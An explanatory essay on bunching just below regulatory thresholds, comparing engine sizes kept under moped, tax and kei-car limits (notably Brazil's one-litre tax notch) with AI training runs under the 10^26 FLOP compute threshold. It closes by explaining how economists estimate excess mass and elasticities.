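# Bunching below regulatory thresholds: engine sizes under tax and licence limits, and AI training runs under compute limits

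## Thresholds, and what it means for products to gather beneath them

Bunching occurs when more cases fall just on the favourable side of a legal threshold than a smooth distribution would put there. Economists developed the study of bunching for taxes, where people have a reason to keep their income just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Kleven (2016) noted in the review *Bunching* that the approach was spreading to other fields. Products can also bunch. Many countries license a moped more lightly than a motorcycle if its engine does not exceed 50 cubic centimetres (cc), so a maker can stay within the limit by building a 49 cc engine.

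A similar question has come up about artificial intelligence. Some laws now attach duties to AI models according to the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and one such threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer operations than that, some far fewer.

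The engine and the training run both fall below a regulatory threshold, but they are examples of the same phenomenon only if, without the rule, the manufacturer would have wanted a bigger engine and the developer a bigger run. Both also need enough control over size to stay below the threshold, and exceeding it must bring a burden worth avoiding. The engine and the run should also be close to their thresholds, since a 50 cc limit does little to explain a 25 cc engine.

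### What the rules measure

A threshold is the number in a rule at which a tax, licence requirement or legal duty begins to apply. The regulated quantity is whatever the rule measures.

Engine thresholds are usually set by displacement, the volume the pistons sweep, measured in cubic centimetres (cc) or litres (1,000 cc). In a single-cylinder engine, this is the cross-sectional area of the cylinder times the length of the piston's stroke. A cylinder 40 millimetres across with a 39-millimetre stroke displaces 49.0 cc, and lengthening the stroke by 0.8 millimetres brings it to 50 cc. An engineer can therefore place an engine within a fraction of a cc of a limit before it is built.

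For AI models, the regulated quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Training uses data to adjust the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, little by little until the model performs well. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 processor, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At the same speed, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such processors a full year.

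Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a hundred times 10^24. On a linear axis one metre long that ends at 10^26, 10^25 is 10 centimetres from the left, 10^24 is 1 centimetre from the left, and every run up to 10^23 falls within the first millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same length. It also shows growth at a constant rate as a straight line, which is useful for training compute because, by Heim and Koessler's figures, it had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about twenty months.

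The logarithmic axis makes bunching harder to judge because runs well below a threshold can look close to it. On a chart that covers six powers of ten, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP appears only a twentieth of the chart's height below the line at 10^26, although it is half the threshold, like a 25 cc engine under a 50 cc limit. The counterpart of a 49 cc engine would be a run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish's statement gives an upper bound for most Claude models, which is consistent with runs at half the threshold or just below it.

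### Notches and kinks

A threshold is a notch if crossing it makes the total tax or burden jump, and a kink if crossing it changes only the rate on amounts above it.

An imaginary annual car tax with a threshold at 1,000 cc could have either a kink or a notch. With a kink, owners pay $1 for each cc up to 1,000 and $3 for each cc beyond, so the tax is $1,000 a year on a 1,000 cc engine and $1,003 on a 1,001 cc engine. With a notch, owners of engines up to 1,000 cc pay $1 per cc, and owners of larger engines pay $3 for every cc, including the first 1,000. The tax on the 1,000 cc engine is still $1,000, but the tax on the 1,001 cc engine is $3,003, which is $2,003 more.

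Notched schedules are common. In 2010, the municipal property tax in one zone of Jerusalem was 40.68 shekels per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones (Slemrod 2013, *Buenas notches*). The higher rate applied to the whole floor area, so going over 120 square metres raised the annual bill at once by 1,682.40 shekels. A notch can also favour products above the threshold. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon carries a tax of $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 carries $5,400 (Sallee and Slemrod 2010, *Car Notches*).

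Licence requirements and safety duties work as notches even where no tax is involved. A rider either needs the motorcycle licence or does not, and a developer either has to notify a regulator about a model or does not. Slemrod observed that some consequences have no natural halfway stage, which makes notches inevitable.

### A firm's choice at a notch

Suppose that each maker of small motorcycles has an ideal engine size, the one that would earn it the most if there were no rule. If it builds a different size, the profit it loses on each machine, in dollars, is twice the square of the difference in cc, so small changes cost little and larger ones cost much more. Now suppose a rule costs the maker $200 for every machine above 50 cc, either as a tax or as the discount buyers demand because they need a full licence. Each maker whose ideal size is above 50 cc can keep its design and lose the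 $200, or shrink the engine to 50 cc.

| Ideal size | Profit lost by shrinking to 50 cc | Burden of keeping the ideal size | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 cc | $8 | $200 | 50 cc |
| 55 cc | $50 | $200 | 50 cc |
| 60 cc | $200 | $200 | either |
| 65 cc | $450 | $200 | 65 cc |

In general, if the burden is F and the loss is k times the squared distance from the ideal size, a maker shrinks its engine to the line whenever its ideal is less than √(F/k) above it. Here that is √(200/2), or 10 cc, so no maker should sell an engine between 50 and 60 cc. A maker whose ideal is 65 cc gains nothing by choosing 58 cc, because it would still bear the full burden and would also lose profit. Raising the burden to $800 doubles the empty range to 20 cc.

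The threshold is a kink if makers pay $20 for each cc above 50 instead of the $200. Makers who want engines between 50 and 55 cc then build at 50, and those who want larger engines build 5 cc less than they want, so the one who wanted 56 builds 51. Engines still bunch at 50 cc, but no gap opens above it.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out the corresponding choice for taxpayers. Part of the gap in their setting is a range that everyone should avoid, whatever they care about, and economists call choices inside it strictly dominated. Slemrod gives the example of a US credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit of 50 percent on up to $2,000 of savings, while a couple with $30,001 received 20 percent. A couple saving the full $2,000 therefore lost $600 of credit by earning the extra dollar. Leaving other taxes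 aside, they had to earn $30,600 to have as much money as at $30,000, so at $30,300 they would have worked more and had less money.

Engines have no such firm boundary. How far the gap extends depends on what an extra cc is worth to each maker, and one with demanding customers may have good reason to sell a 52 cc engine. The same holds for a developer choosing the size of a training run. Heim and Koessler argued that reducing a model's training compute will generally reduce its capabilities, and the developer would have to weigh this loss against the duties that apply above the threshold.

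Even where a range is strictly dominated, some people stay in it. Kleven and Waseem estimated that 50 to 80 percent of self-employed Pakistanis with incomes in such ranges did not respond to the notch. They attributed this to frictions, such as the difficulty of adjusting and unawareness of the rule. The range just above a threshold is therefore more often sparsely populated than empty.

### What a histogram would show

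In a hypothetical chart of all the small motorcycle engines on sale, with one bar for each cc, every bar from 40 to 70 cc would stand at ten engines if there were no threshold. This is the counterfactual distribution. With a threshold at 50 cc and some frictions, the bar that ends at 50 cc rises to 70 engines, the ten bars between 50 and 60 cc drop to four each, and the rest stay at ten.

The excess mass is the number of engines just below the threshold in excess of the counterfactual, here 60. The missing mass is the shortfall just above the threshold, where each of ten bars has six engines too few, for a total of 60. The two are equal here because every engine missing from above the threshold has moved below it. If the burden had led some makers to drop a model altogether, the missing mass would be larger than the excess mass. The tall bar is bunching, but it counts as strategic bunching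 only if it arose because firms chose their position in response to the rule.

Researchers can't observe the counterfactual distribution in real data, so they have to estimate it. The size of the excess mass they find depends on how they estimate that distribution.

The size of a pile-up also depends on whether researchers count designs or units sold. A count of designs gives every engine the same weight, however many are sold. The two counts differ widely in Sallee and Slemrod's figures for a Canadian scheme of taxes and rebates on fuel economy. In the 2008 model year, 156 of 1,071 vehicle configurations were taxed, which was about 15 percent of designs but 2 percent of sales. Only 32 configurations earned a rebate, but they made up 8 percent of sales. If redesigning a vehicle has a fixed cost, makers have most reason to adjust their best-selling models, so a pile-up may be stronger in sales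 than in designs.

The value reported to an authority can change even when the thing it describes does not. Slemrod relayed an anecdote about Jerusalem residents who buy two adjacent apartments of less than 120 square metres each and knock down the wall between them, while the tax office still records two small apartments. Kleven and Waseem's evidence suggested that, among Pakistani wage earners, about two-thirds of the response to the tax notches was a real change and the rest was a change in reporting.

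Training compute leaves similar room for interpretation. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that it had no standard method of measurement, and that people could dispute whether to include work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model on selected examples. McCandlish counts models released, which correspond to designs, and doesn't measure how much people use each one. The count relies on the company's own figures. The company clarified that these include the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

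### Three ways a pile-up can arise

One explanation for a tall bar just under a threshold in a histogram is that firms aimed below the line, as the makers in the worked example did. In Britain, the annual vehicle tax rose in steps with engine size until 2001, and Sallee and Slemrod suggested that this may be why so many cars there have engines of 1,399 cc.

Lawmakers may also set a threshold just above where products already are. A legislature that wants to spare the mopeds on the road will choose a limit slightly above their engine size. A regulator who wants to cover only the next generation of AI models will choose a number slightly above the largest existing run. In both cases, products lie just under the threshold when it takes effect, even though no firm aimed for it. For AI, growth can add to the effect. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they take about twenty months to go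 from a tenth of any threshold to the threshold itself.

Lastly, firms and lawmakers may both have chosen a round number. People favour round numbers for reasons unrelated to the law, and economists call the resulting pile-up heaping. In Kleven and Waseem's data, almost 60 percent of the self-employed reported an income in even thousands of rupees, and many reported exactly 250,000 rupees, which was not a tax threshold. The real thresholds were also round numbers, so attributing the whole pile-up at each one to tax would have overstated the response. The limits of 50 cc, 1.0 litre and 10^26 are round too, and an engineer might choose any of them as a target without having read the rule. A single tall bar can include products that got there in each of these ways.

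## Engines built just under 50 cc and 1.0 litre

An engine's displacement depends on the bore (the diameter of each cylinder), the stroke (the distance each piston travels) and the number of cylinders:

displacement = π/4 × bore² × stroke × number of cylinders

Engine displacement is in cc when the bore and stroke are measured in centimetres. In a single-cylinder engine with a 40 mm bore, lengthening the stroke by about 0.8 mm raises the displacement from 49 cc to 50 cc.

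The margin can be even smaller on a car engine. Fiat introduced a three-cylinder Firefly engine in Brazil in 2016. The Brazilian motoring site Autoentusiastas (2016) gave its displacement as 999 cc and its stroke as 86.5 mm, which implies a bore of 70.0 mm. Lengthening the stroke by 0.12 mm would take the engine past 1,000 cc. Widening each cylinder by 0.05 mm would do the same, since the displacement formula squares the bore.

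Fiat had earlier made a change of this size to get above a threshold. Italy limited cars under 1.3 litres to 130 km/h on its motorways and allowed larger ones to travel at 140 km/h. Fiat's engine was just under the threshold at 1,297 cc, so the company widened the cylinders from 76.0 to 76.1 mm, which increased the engine size to 1,301 cc.

Such precision is very easy for a designer to achieve, so a maker that wants to stay under a limit has little reason to leave a wide margin. But a maker may also choose 999 cc because it wants to call its car a "1.0". The reason can't be determined from the engine size alone. It helps to know when the maker chose the size and which engines it sold where the limit did not apply.

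### Mopeds and the 50 cc line

Under European Union Regulation 168/2013, a two-wheel petrol moped may have an engine of no more than 50 cc, go no faster than 45 km/h and produce no more than 4 kilowatts (kW) of power. Riding a moped within these limits requires only the lightest class of licence, which member states may grant from the age of 14.

A rider who stays under 50 cc also gives up speed. RAC's *Speed limits in Italy*, a guide for British drivers, lists a limit of 45 km/h for mopeds outside towns, against 90 km/h for motorcycles of up to 125 cc. Riders therefore have to weigh the extra speed of a larger engine against the trouble of getting the bigger licence. Those who already hold a motorcycle licence avoid that trouble, so a 50 cc machine offers them little beyond its lower price.

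A 49 cc engine is weak evidence that the displacement limit is keeping the engine small, because the class also limits speed and power. A maker that has to keep a machine below 45 km/h might choose a small engine even without a displacement limit.

Until December 1971, 16-year-olds in Britain could ride motorcycles of up to 250 cc. After that they could ride only mopeds, which had to have an engine of no more than 50 cc and pedals that could propel the machine. Manufacturers soon sold small sports motorcycles with pedals attached, the best known of which was Yamaha's 49 cc FS1-E. Japanese manufacturers already built 50 cc engines for their domestic moped class, so they mainly had to add pedals. Sallee and Slemrod describe a similar response in Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Manufacturers there soon offered a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and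 upholstered seats in the back.

Japan's own 50 cc class is more informative because the government changed both the burden of moving to a larger class and, later, the limit itself. Under the old definition, a Class 1 moped could displace at most 50 cc. According to a Honda history of its motorcycles, anyone with an ordinary driving licence may ride one, while Class 2 machines, which go up to 125 cc, require a motorcycle licence. The first Super Cub, a small motorcycle that Honda launched in 1958, had a 40 × 39 mm cylinder (bore × stroke) and displaced 49.0 cc.

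Honda's *Long-selling Super Cub 50, Super Cub 110, Super Cub 50 Pro* (2017) announced a restyled Super Cub 50 and Super Cub 110 that went on sale on the same day. One engine was under the 50 cc limit and the other was far above it, with nothing at 55 or 60 cc. The theory of notches predicts this gap, because a buyer prepared to get the motorcycle licence had little reason to settle for 5 cc more. However, this is only one manufacturer's range, and a manufacturer with only two engines will leave a gap somewhere.

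Getting a licence to ride motorcycles above 50 cc became easier in July 2018, when Japan, after lobbying by Honda and other makers, made it possible to earn the Class 2 licence in as little as two days. Honda says it responded with a series of 125 cc models, including the Monkey 125 and the Super Cub C125, and that Japanese motorcycle sales recovered to more than 400,000 in 2021. An easier licence would be expected to increase the number of motorcycles above 50 cc, but Honda's history has no comparison that would separate the licence's effect from other reasons for the recovery.

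Shipments of motorcycles of 50 cc or less fell from about 1.98 million in 1980 to about 90,000 in 2023, according to the news site Nordot, which cited the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. Nordot attributed the recent decline to electric bicycles and electric scooters. The 50 cc limit stayed the same throughout, so sales below a threshold can fall by 95 percent for reasons unrelated to it.

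### Japan's change of 2025

Stricter emissions standards for Japanese mopeds were due in November 2025, and 50 cc engines had difficulty meeting them, so the government widened the moped class. According to *About the New Standard Motorized Bicycles*, a notice from Inagi City in Tokyo, the class has since 1 April 2025 also included machines of up to 125 cc with a maximum output of 4.0 kW or less. They carry the same white number plates as 50 cc mopeds and follow the same licence and traffic rules.

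Honda decided in 2024 to stop making 50 cc Cubs. To replace them, it lowered the output of its existing 110 cc Class 2 models so that they qualified for Class 1, according to Jiji Press' *Honda to Launch New Mopeds Meeting New Emissions Rules* (2025). Honda's *Super Cub 110 Lite* gives the new maximum output as 3.7 kW and says the company limited the engine to meet the class requirements. The scooter in Honda's *Dio110 Lite* has the same limit. Yamaha chose a larger engine, and its president said in December 2025 that the company would release a 125 cc moped in March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Yamaha to Launch 125 cc Moped Meeting New Regulations* (2025).

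These machines are relevant to the doubt about Europe's mopeds. Once displacement was free to rise and only power remained tightly limited, Honda and Yamaha used engines of more than twice 50 cc. The power limit now shapes Honda's machines, and the company set both models 0.3 kW below it.

The emissions standards would have pushed Honda away from 50 cc even if the moped class had stayed as it was, so the new engine sizes do not show what Honda would have built in earlier years without a 50 cc limit. The reduced power is better evidence of the licence rules' effect, because Honda states the reason for it and sells more powerful versions of the same engine to riders with the bigger licence.

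Sales targets for the replacements are also small. Visordown's *Honda reveals Super Cub successor in Japan* gives annual targets of 6,500 for the Super Cub and 9,000 for the Dio, which together equal about a sixth of the 50 cc machines that all makers shipped in 2023.

### Brazil's tax line at 1.0 litre

Brazil has the best-documented case of car makers responding to a limit on displacement. Its federal tax on manufactured goods, the IPI, is charged as a percentage of a car's factory price. In 1990 the government set a rate of 20 percent for cars with one-litre engines. Larger cars paid 32, 37 or 42 percent depending on size and power, according to a 2001 article by Rogério Louro Alves on the trade site Just Auto. According to The Truth About Cars' *Dispatches do Brasil* (2013), the lower rate applied to engines from 800 cc to 1.0 litre, and the government wanted to reduce fuel consumption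 and make cars cheaper.

The line at 1.0 litre is a notch, because the higher rate applies to the whole price. By 2001 the rates were 10 percent for cars up to 1.0 litre and 25 percent for the rest. The tax on a car with a factory price of $6,000 was therefore $600 with a 999 cc engine and $1,500 with a 1,001 cc engine.

Fiat responded first, launching the Uno Mille in August 1990. It was a basic version of the Uno hatchback with a 994 cc engine. Stellantis, the group that now owns Fiat, credits this model with opening Brazil's one-litre segment. The engine belonged to a family that Fiat had built in Brazil since 1976. The original version had four cylinders with a 76.0 mm bore and a 57.8 mm stroke, which gives 1,049 cc. For the Mille, Fiat kept the bore and shortened the stroke to 54.8 mm, which brought the engine below one litre.

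Accounts differ on whether Fiat shortened the stroke because of the tax. According to one, the company developed the 994 cc version for the new tax class. Oficina Brasil's *Volkswagen Gol 1000*, from a Brazilian magazine for car mechanics, says that Fiat already had the engine and had previously only exported it to Europe. The Truth About Cars reports that Fiat had its one-litre car ready in 60 days, which fits an existing engine better, since a shorter stroke needs a new crankshaft and the tooling to make it. If Oficina Brasil is right, the tax changed which engine Fiat sold in Brazil but not how Fiat designed it, so the response would appear in full in a count of sales but not in a worldwide count of engine designs.

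Fiat's rivals are a clearer case. Volkswagen had no one-litre engine for its Gol hatchback, so its engineers made one from a 1.6-litre engine. They reduced the bore to 70.3 mm and the stroke to 64.2 mm, for a four-cylinder total of 997 cc. These changes required new mechanical parts throughout the engine. The Gol 1000 went on sale in September 1992, more than two years after the Mille.

Ford's path to a one-litre car, described in Oficina Brasil's *Escort Hobby*, shows the trade-off most clearly. Ford and Volkswagen at the time shared a Brazilian holding company, Autolatina. Its managers at first rejected one-litre engines because internal studies had found that prototypes were slower, less economical and less safe than the 1.6-litre versions. But Ford's dealers were losing money every month, because the cheapest Ford, a 1.6-litre Escort, cost 40 percent more than the Mille. In 1991 the dealers'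 association hired Clóvis de Moraes, a racing driver and engine tuner, to build a one-litre Escort and prove that it could work.

Moraes started from the same 1.6-litre engine that Volkswagen's engineers later used. He machined a crankshaft from a block of steel, made new connecting rods and took the pistons from an old 1.3-litre Escort engine. His cylinders measured 71.5 × 62.1 mm, for a total of 997 cc. Volkswagen's engineers reduced the engine differently but reached the same displacement, 3 cc below the tax line.

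| | Escort 1.6 | One-litre prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 164 km/h | 142 km/h |
| Time from 0 to 100 km/h | 12.3 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Fuel economy in town | 11.2 km per litre | 11.2 km per litre |

The one-litre engine made the Escort much slower and saved no fuel in town, although the prototype still had the 1.6-litre car's gearbox, which suited it badly. But the smaller engine also lowered the tax rate to only 10 percent and the final price by 8 to 15 percent. Autolatina and the dealers disagreed about whether the lower price would matter more to buyers than these drawbacks, and sales of the Mille and then the Gol showed that it did. Ford prepared a stripped-down Escort with the 1.6-litre engine, waited to see how the Gol 1000 sold, and switched to the one-litre engine in August 1993.

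The dealers commissioned the prototype to get the lower tax, and the factory's version followed, so Ford's motive does not have to be inferred from a histogram of engine sizes. The case also shows that a market can adjust slowly. Fiat took about two months and Ford took three years, so a count of models in 1991 would have shown only a weak response to a large tax difference.

### How far Brazil's sales moved

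In February 1993 the Brazilian government and the car industry signed an agreement on the "popular car", which cut the IPI, a federal tax on manufactured goods, to 0.1 percent for one-litre models. Autoentusiastas' *O fim do carro popular* (2021) reports that these models rose from 15.5 percent of sales in 1992 to 69.8 percent in 2001. The 0.1 percent rate lasted two years, according to the motoring journalist Pedro Kutney, who counts 18 changes to the tax on one-litre cars in three decades.

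Alves gives a one-litre share of 4.3 percent for 1990. ANFAVEA's *Anuário da Indústria Automobilística Brasileira* (2008), the yearbook of Brazil's car makers' association, records 532,906 new cars registered that year, so 4.3 percent would be about 22,900 cars. Oficina Brasil puts 1990 sales of the Fiat Uno Mille at 20,646, all from August onwards, so very few one-litre cars were sold before the tax cut. Some accounts give the 1990 share as 10.4 percent, but that would require about 55,000 cars, more than twice the sales of the Uno Mille, with which Fiat had just opened the class.

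The shares and registrations together imply that annual sales of one-litre cars rose from about 23,000 in 1990 to about 904,000 in 2001, while sales of cars with larger engines fell from about 510,000 to about 391,000. One-litre cars gained more than seven times as many sales as cars with larger engines lost.

Part of the difference must be new demand, since cheap cars attracted buyers who would otherwise have bought a used car or none. But the Brazilian market might have grown a lot without the tax cut, and some of that growth would have gone to larger engines, so the fall of 119,000 probably understates the missing mass.

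Alves wrote that a basic one-litre car could cost $4,000 less than the same model with a larger engine, but at 2001 rates, tax accounts for only $900 of that difference on a factory price of $6,000. The cheapest one-litre cars also had less equipment. The first of them lacked a cigarette lighter, and the Gol 1000 had no right-hand mirror as standard. The 70 percent share therefore measures demand for the whole cheap package, not just the small engine.

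Other details in Alves's article are more direct evidence of the tax's effect. In 2000, 93 percent of the Gols sold had the one-litre engine. Eighteen one-litre models were on sale, including estate cars and saloons, and several existed only in Brazil, such as the one-litre versions of the Ford Ka and the Seat Ibiza. Alves explained that makers had invested heavily in one-litre cars even though they had little appeal in other markets except as the cheapest version of a range.

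Volkswagen even sold a turbocharged one-litre Gol with 112 horsepower for about $11,500. A turbocharger forces extra air into the engine, which raises power without adding displacement. Buyers of that car plainly wanted performance, and a larger engine would have been the simplest way to provide it, but Volkswagen chose a more complicated engine that stayed below the one-litre threshold.

According to Alves's figures, the five best-selling of the 18 models made up 80 percent of one-litre sales in 2000, when the Gol sold 226,036 units and the Seat Ibiza 457.

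### When the tax difference shrank

If the tax caused the concentration, the concentration should weaken as the tax difference narrows. Kutney writes that the gap between the rates narrowed after 2004 and the share of one-litre cars then gradually declined. *Governo quer adiar novamente alta do IPI de veículos* (A Gazeta do Acre, 2013) gives the rates before a temporary cut in May 2012 as 7 percent for one-litre cars and 11 percent for cars of up to 2.0 litres, and Kutney gives the rates for 2022. Alzira Rodrigues, using ANFAVEA's data, puts the share at 56.5 percent in 2006, 32.7 percent in 2016 and 54.5 percent in 2022.

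| Year | IPI up to 1.0 litre | IPI on larger engines | Gap in percentage points | One-litre share of cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20% | 32–42% | 12–22 | 4.3% |
| 2001 | 10% | 25% | 15 | 69.8% |
| 2011 | 7% | 11% | 4 | 45.2% |
| 2022 | 5.2% | 8.3% | 3.1 | 54.5% |

The last two rows give the usual rates for cars of up to 2.0 litres that run on either petrol or ethanol. From 2001 to 2011 the gap and the share fell together, which supports the view that the tax was a cause. After 2016 the share rose again, although the gap was only about three points. Rodrigues attributes the recovery to one-litre turbocharged engines, which helped makers meet the efficiency demands of two government programmes, Inovar-Auto and Rota 2030. Kutney also credits these engines, for their combination of power and economy. He notes that cars with them cost more than comparable cars with ordinary 1.3 or 1.6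 litre engines, and argues that makers keep the tax saving as profit.

By 2022 more than half of new Brazilian cars were again below the 1.0-litre line, but the tax was probably a minor reason. An analyst with only the 2022 figures could easily mistake this share for a strong response to the tax. The line may still explain the exact size of the turbocharged engines, since a maker that wants a small, efficient engine can build it at 999 cc as easily as at 1,050 cc, and the 999 cc engine is taxed at a lower rate.

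Carmakers were divided over the policy. In 2001 their association wanted a single tax rate between 10 and 25 percent, because the investment in one-litre engines served only the Brazilian market. Fiat and the car dealers' federation opposed the change and warned that prices would rise. Fiat had reason to favour the one-litre threshold. Its market share had grown from 15.3 percent in 1990 to 21.1 percent in 1992, as Oficina Brasil's *Fiat Uno Mille ELX* records, while its rivals were still preparing their one-litre cars.

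### Kei cars and Korean light cars

Japan's kei cars, a class of very small cars, are taxed less and, in many areas, are exempt from the rule that buyers must prove access to a parking space. The government raised the class's displacement limit from 360 to 550 cc in 1976 and to 660 cc in 1990, and manufacturers enlarged their engines each time. The Subaru 360 of 1958 had a 356 cc engine. After the first change, Subaru moved to 490 cc in 1976 and 544 cc a year later. Suzuki's Alto went from 547 to 657 cc after the second, and current kei engines from Suzuki, Daihatsu and Honda displace 657 or 658 cc.

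Round numbers or a natural size for a small engine can't easily explain this sequence, because the preferred size changed whenever the limit did. The permitted length of a kei car also grew in 1976 and 1990, and a longer, heavier car needs more power. That could explain why engines grew, but not why they stopped within a few cc of 550 and then of 660. Subaru's 490 cc engine shows that the first product after a change in the limit may be a stopgap that uses only part of the new allowance.

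South Korea gives light cars tax reductions and cheaper tolls and parking. The engine limit for these cars was 800 cc until the end of 2007 and has been 1,000 cc since. Daewoo's Matiz had a 796 cc engine under the old limit, and its 2009 successor had a 995 cc engine. Hyundai sold the Atos with a 798 cc engine at home and exported it with a 999 cc engine. The export version is fairly direct evidence of what Hyundai would have preferred to build without the domestic limit.

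The Kia Morning is a counterexample from the same country. It went on sale in Korea in 2004 with a 999 cc engine and became a light car when the limit rose to 1,000 cc in 2008, without any change to its displacement. Soon afterwards, the new Matiz was also just below the limit. Engine sizes from that period alone would not show that only the Matiz had moved there after the rule changed.

### India's 350 cc line and other engine taxes

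In India, the best-known motorcycle below the 350 cc tax threshold predates the threshold. On 22 September 2025 the government cut the goods and services tax on motorcycles of up to 350 cc from 28 to 18 percent and raised the rate on larger ones from 31 percent, including a surcharge, to 40 percent. This widened the gap between the two rates from 3 percentage points to 22.

Royal Enfield, which dominates this part of the market, introduced its 349 cc engine in 2020, so that engine cannot be a response to the 2025 rates. It might have been a response to the older surcharge, which had applied above 350 cc since 2017, but the company's previous engine already displaced 346 cc before the surcharge began. The government may instead have chosen the 350 cc limit because of the motorcycles already on the road.

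The new rates gave makers of slightly larger engines a reason to shrink them. The Indian company Bajaj builds two motorcycles with such engines, KTM's 390 Duke (399 cc) and Triumph's Speed 400 (398 cc). A new version of either just under 350 cc would be much better evidence of strategic bunching than the Royal Enfield, because its maker would have cut about 50 cc from a design that already sold.

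Other countries also base taxes on displacement. Sallee and Slemrod mention Malaysia, where registration fees and fuel subsidies depend on it. They also suggest that Britain's annual vehicle tax explains its many 1,399 cc cars. Britain's tax on fuel that employers provide for company cars is a better fit, because it changed at 1,400 cc. The engine-size step in the annual tax was at 1,100 cc when Britain introduced the step in 1999, and it later moved to 1,549 cc.

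There appears to be no published bunching estimate for engine displacement. Sallee and Slemrod estimated bunching in fuel economy, and Ito and Sallee (2014) estimated it in the weight of Japanese cars. The other evidence doesn't show how engines are distributed by displacement. For Brazil, it consists of sales shares and the histories of particular engines, and for mopeds, kei vehicles, Korea and India, it comes mostly from individual models.

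Brazil's published shares by engine size cannot be used to estimate bunching, because they follow the tax classes: up to 1.0 litre, from 1.0 to 2.0 litres, and above 2.0 litres. A 1,050 cc engine falls in the same class as a 1,900 cc engine, so the shares cannot show a pile-up at 999 cc or a gap above 1,000 cc. An estimate would need the exact displacement of every model on sale, ideally with the number sold and figures from before the 1990 tax cut.

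## How economists measure bunching

A researcher who had the exact displacement of every model on sale could draw a histogram and use the bars further from the threshold to estimate the counterfactual, which is the distribution there would have been without the threshold. This method assumes that the counterfactual distribution is smooth.

### The standard procedure

Many studies of kinks follow a procedure that Chetty and colleagues used in 2011 to study Danish wage earners. At the threshold for Denmark's top income tax, the amount a worker keeps from an extra krone falls by about 30 percent. The procedure has six steps:

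1. Sort the cases into bins of equal width by their distance from the threshold. The Danish bins were 1,000 kroner wide and reached 50,000 kroner to either side.
2. Leave out a window around the threshold, where the tax may have changed the counts. The Danish window was 15 bins wide.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts in the other bins.
4. Extend the curve across the window. Its height there is the estimated counterfactual.
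5. Subtract the counterfactual from the actual counts in the window. The differences add up to the excess mass.
6. Repeat the calculation many times on artificially varied data to find the margin of error.

A single regression covers steps 2 to 4:

C_j = β₀ + β₁Z_j + β₂Z_j² + … + β_q Z_j^q + Σ γ_i · 1[Z_j = i] + ε_j

- C_j is the number of cases in bin j.
- Z_j is the distance of bin j from the threshold, counted in bins, so the bin at the threshold has Z = 0.
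- q is the degree of the polynomial, which sets how many bends the curve can have. Chetty and colleagues used 7.
- β₀ to β_q are the coefficients that give the curve its shape.
- Σ adds up one term for each bin i in the window, from −R to R. R is the number of bins left out on each side, which was 7 in the Danish study.
- 1[Z_j = i] equals 1 if bin j is the window bin i, and 0 otherwise.
- γ_i is the gap between the actual count in window bin i and the curve.
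- ε_j is the remaining error in bin j.

Because each bin in the window has its own γ, the counts there don't affect the curve. The counterfactual Ĉ_j is the polynomial part alone, and the excess mass B is the sum of the γs. Researchers usually divide B by the average counterfactual count per bin in the window to get b, the number of bins' worth of excess cases.

The people who bunch at a kink come from above it, so the bins to the right of the window hold too few people, and a curve fitted to them is too low. Chetty and colleagues corrected for this by raising the counts on that side until the counterfactual contained as many people as the actual distribution. Since the size of the correction depends on B, they repeated the estimate until B stopped changing.

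The estimate of b was 0.81, so the excess mass was 81 percent of the number of people in an average bin. For school teachers, b was 3.54, and for the military it was indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers calculate the standard error of b with a bootstrap. They draw at random, with replacement, from the regression errors ε_j, add the draws to the fitted counts and estimate b again. The standard deviation of b over many such rounds is the standard error, which was 0.05 in the Danish study. Because the data covered the whole population, this figure reflects how badly the polynomial fits the counts rather than sampling error. The same would be true for a complete list of engine models. A small standard error would not prove that the curve was right inside the window, where it cannot be tested.

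The Danish study had a better check because the government moved the threshold from year to year. Between 1997 and 2001, the pile-up followed the legal threshold. If people had merely kept their old position in the distribution, it would have followed inflation or average wages instead.

### From a kink to an elasticity

Tax economists measure how strongly people respond to taxes as well as how many bunch. They express the strength of the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in taxable income when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, estimated this elasticity from bunching.

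Without a kink, the people who now bunch would have had incomes somewhat above the threshold. If incomes there are spread evenly, the number of bunchers shows how far up that range extends. Dekker, Strohmaier and Bosch (2016), in *A Data-Driven Procedure to Determine the Bunching Window*, give the formula in its short form:

e = Δz / (k × ln[(1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₂)])

Here e is the elasticity, k is the threshold, τ₁ and τ₂ are the tax rates below and above it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Δz is b multiplied by the bin width. Suppose the tax rate rises from 42 to 52 percent at €50,000, the excess mass b is 2, and each bin is €100 wide. Then Δz is €200 and e is 200/(50,000 × 0.189), or about 0.02. A tax change that cuts what people keep of each extra euro by 10 percent would lower their incomes by about 0.2 percent.

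Saez's own formula allows the distribution to have a different height on each side of the threshold:

B = (k/2) × (h₋ + h₊/r^e) × (r^e − 1), where r = (1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₂)

B is again the excess mass, and h₋ and h₊ are the numbers of people per dollar of income just below and just above the kink. The researcher measures everything except e, then solves for e. In US tax returns, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where income tax begins, but none at any other kink.

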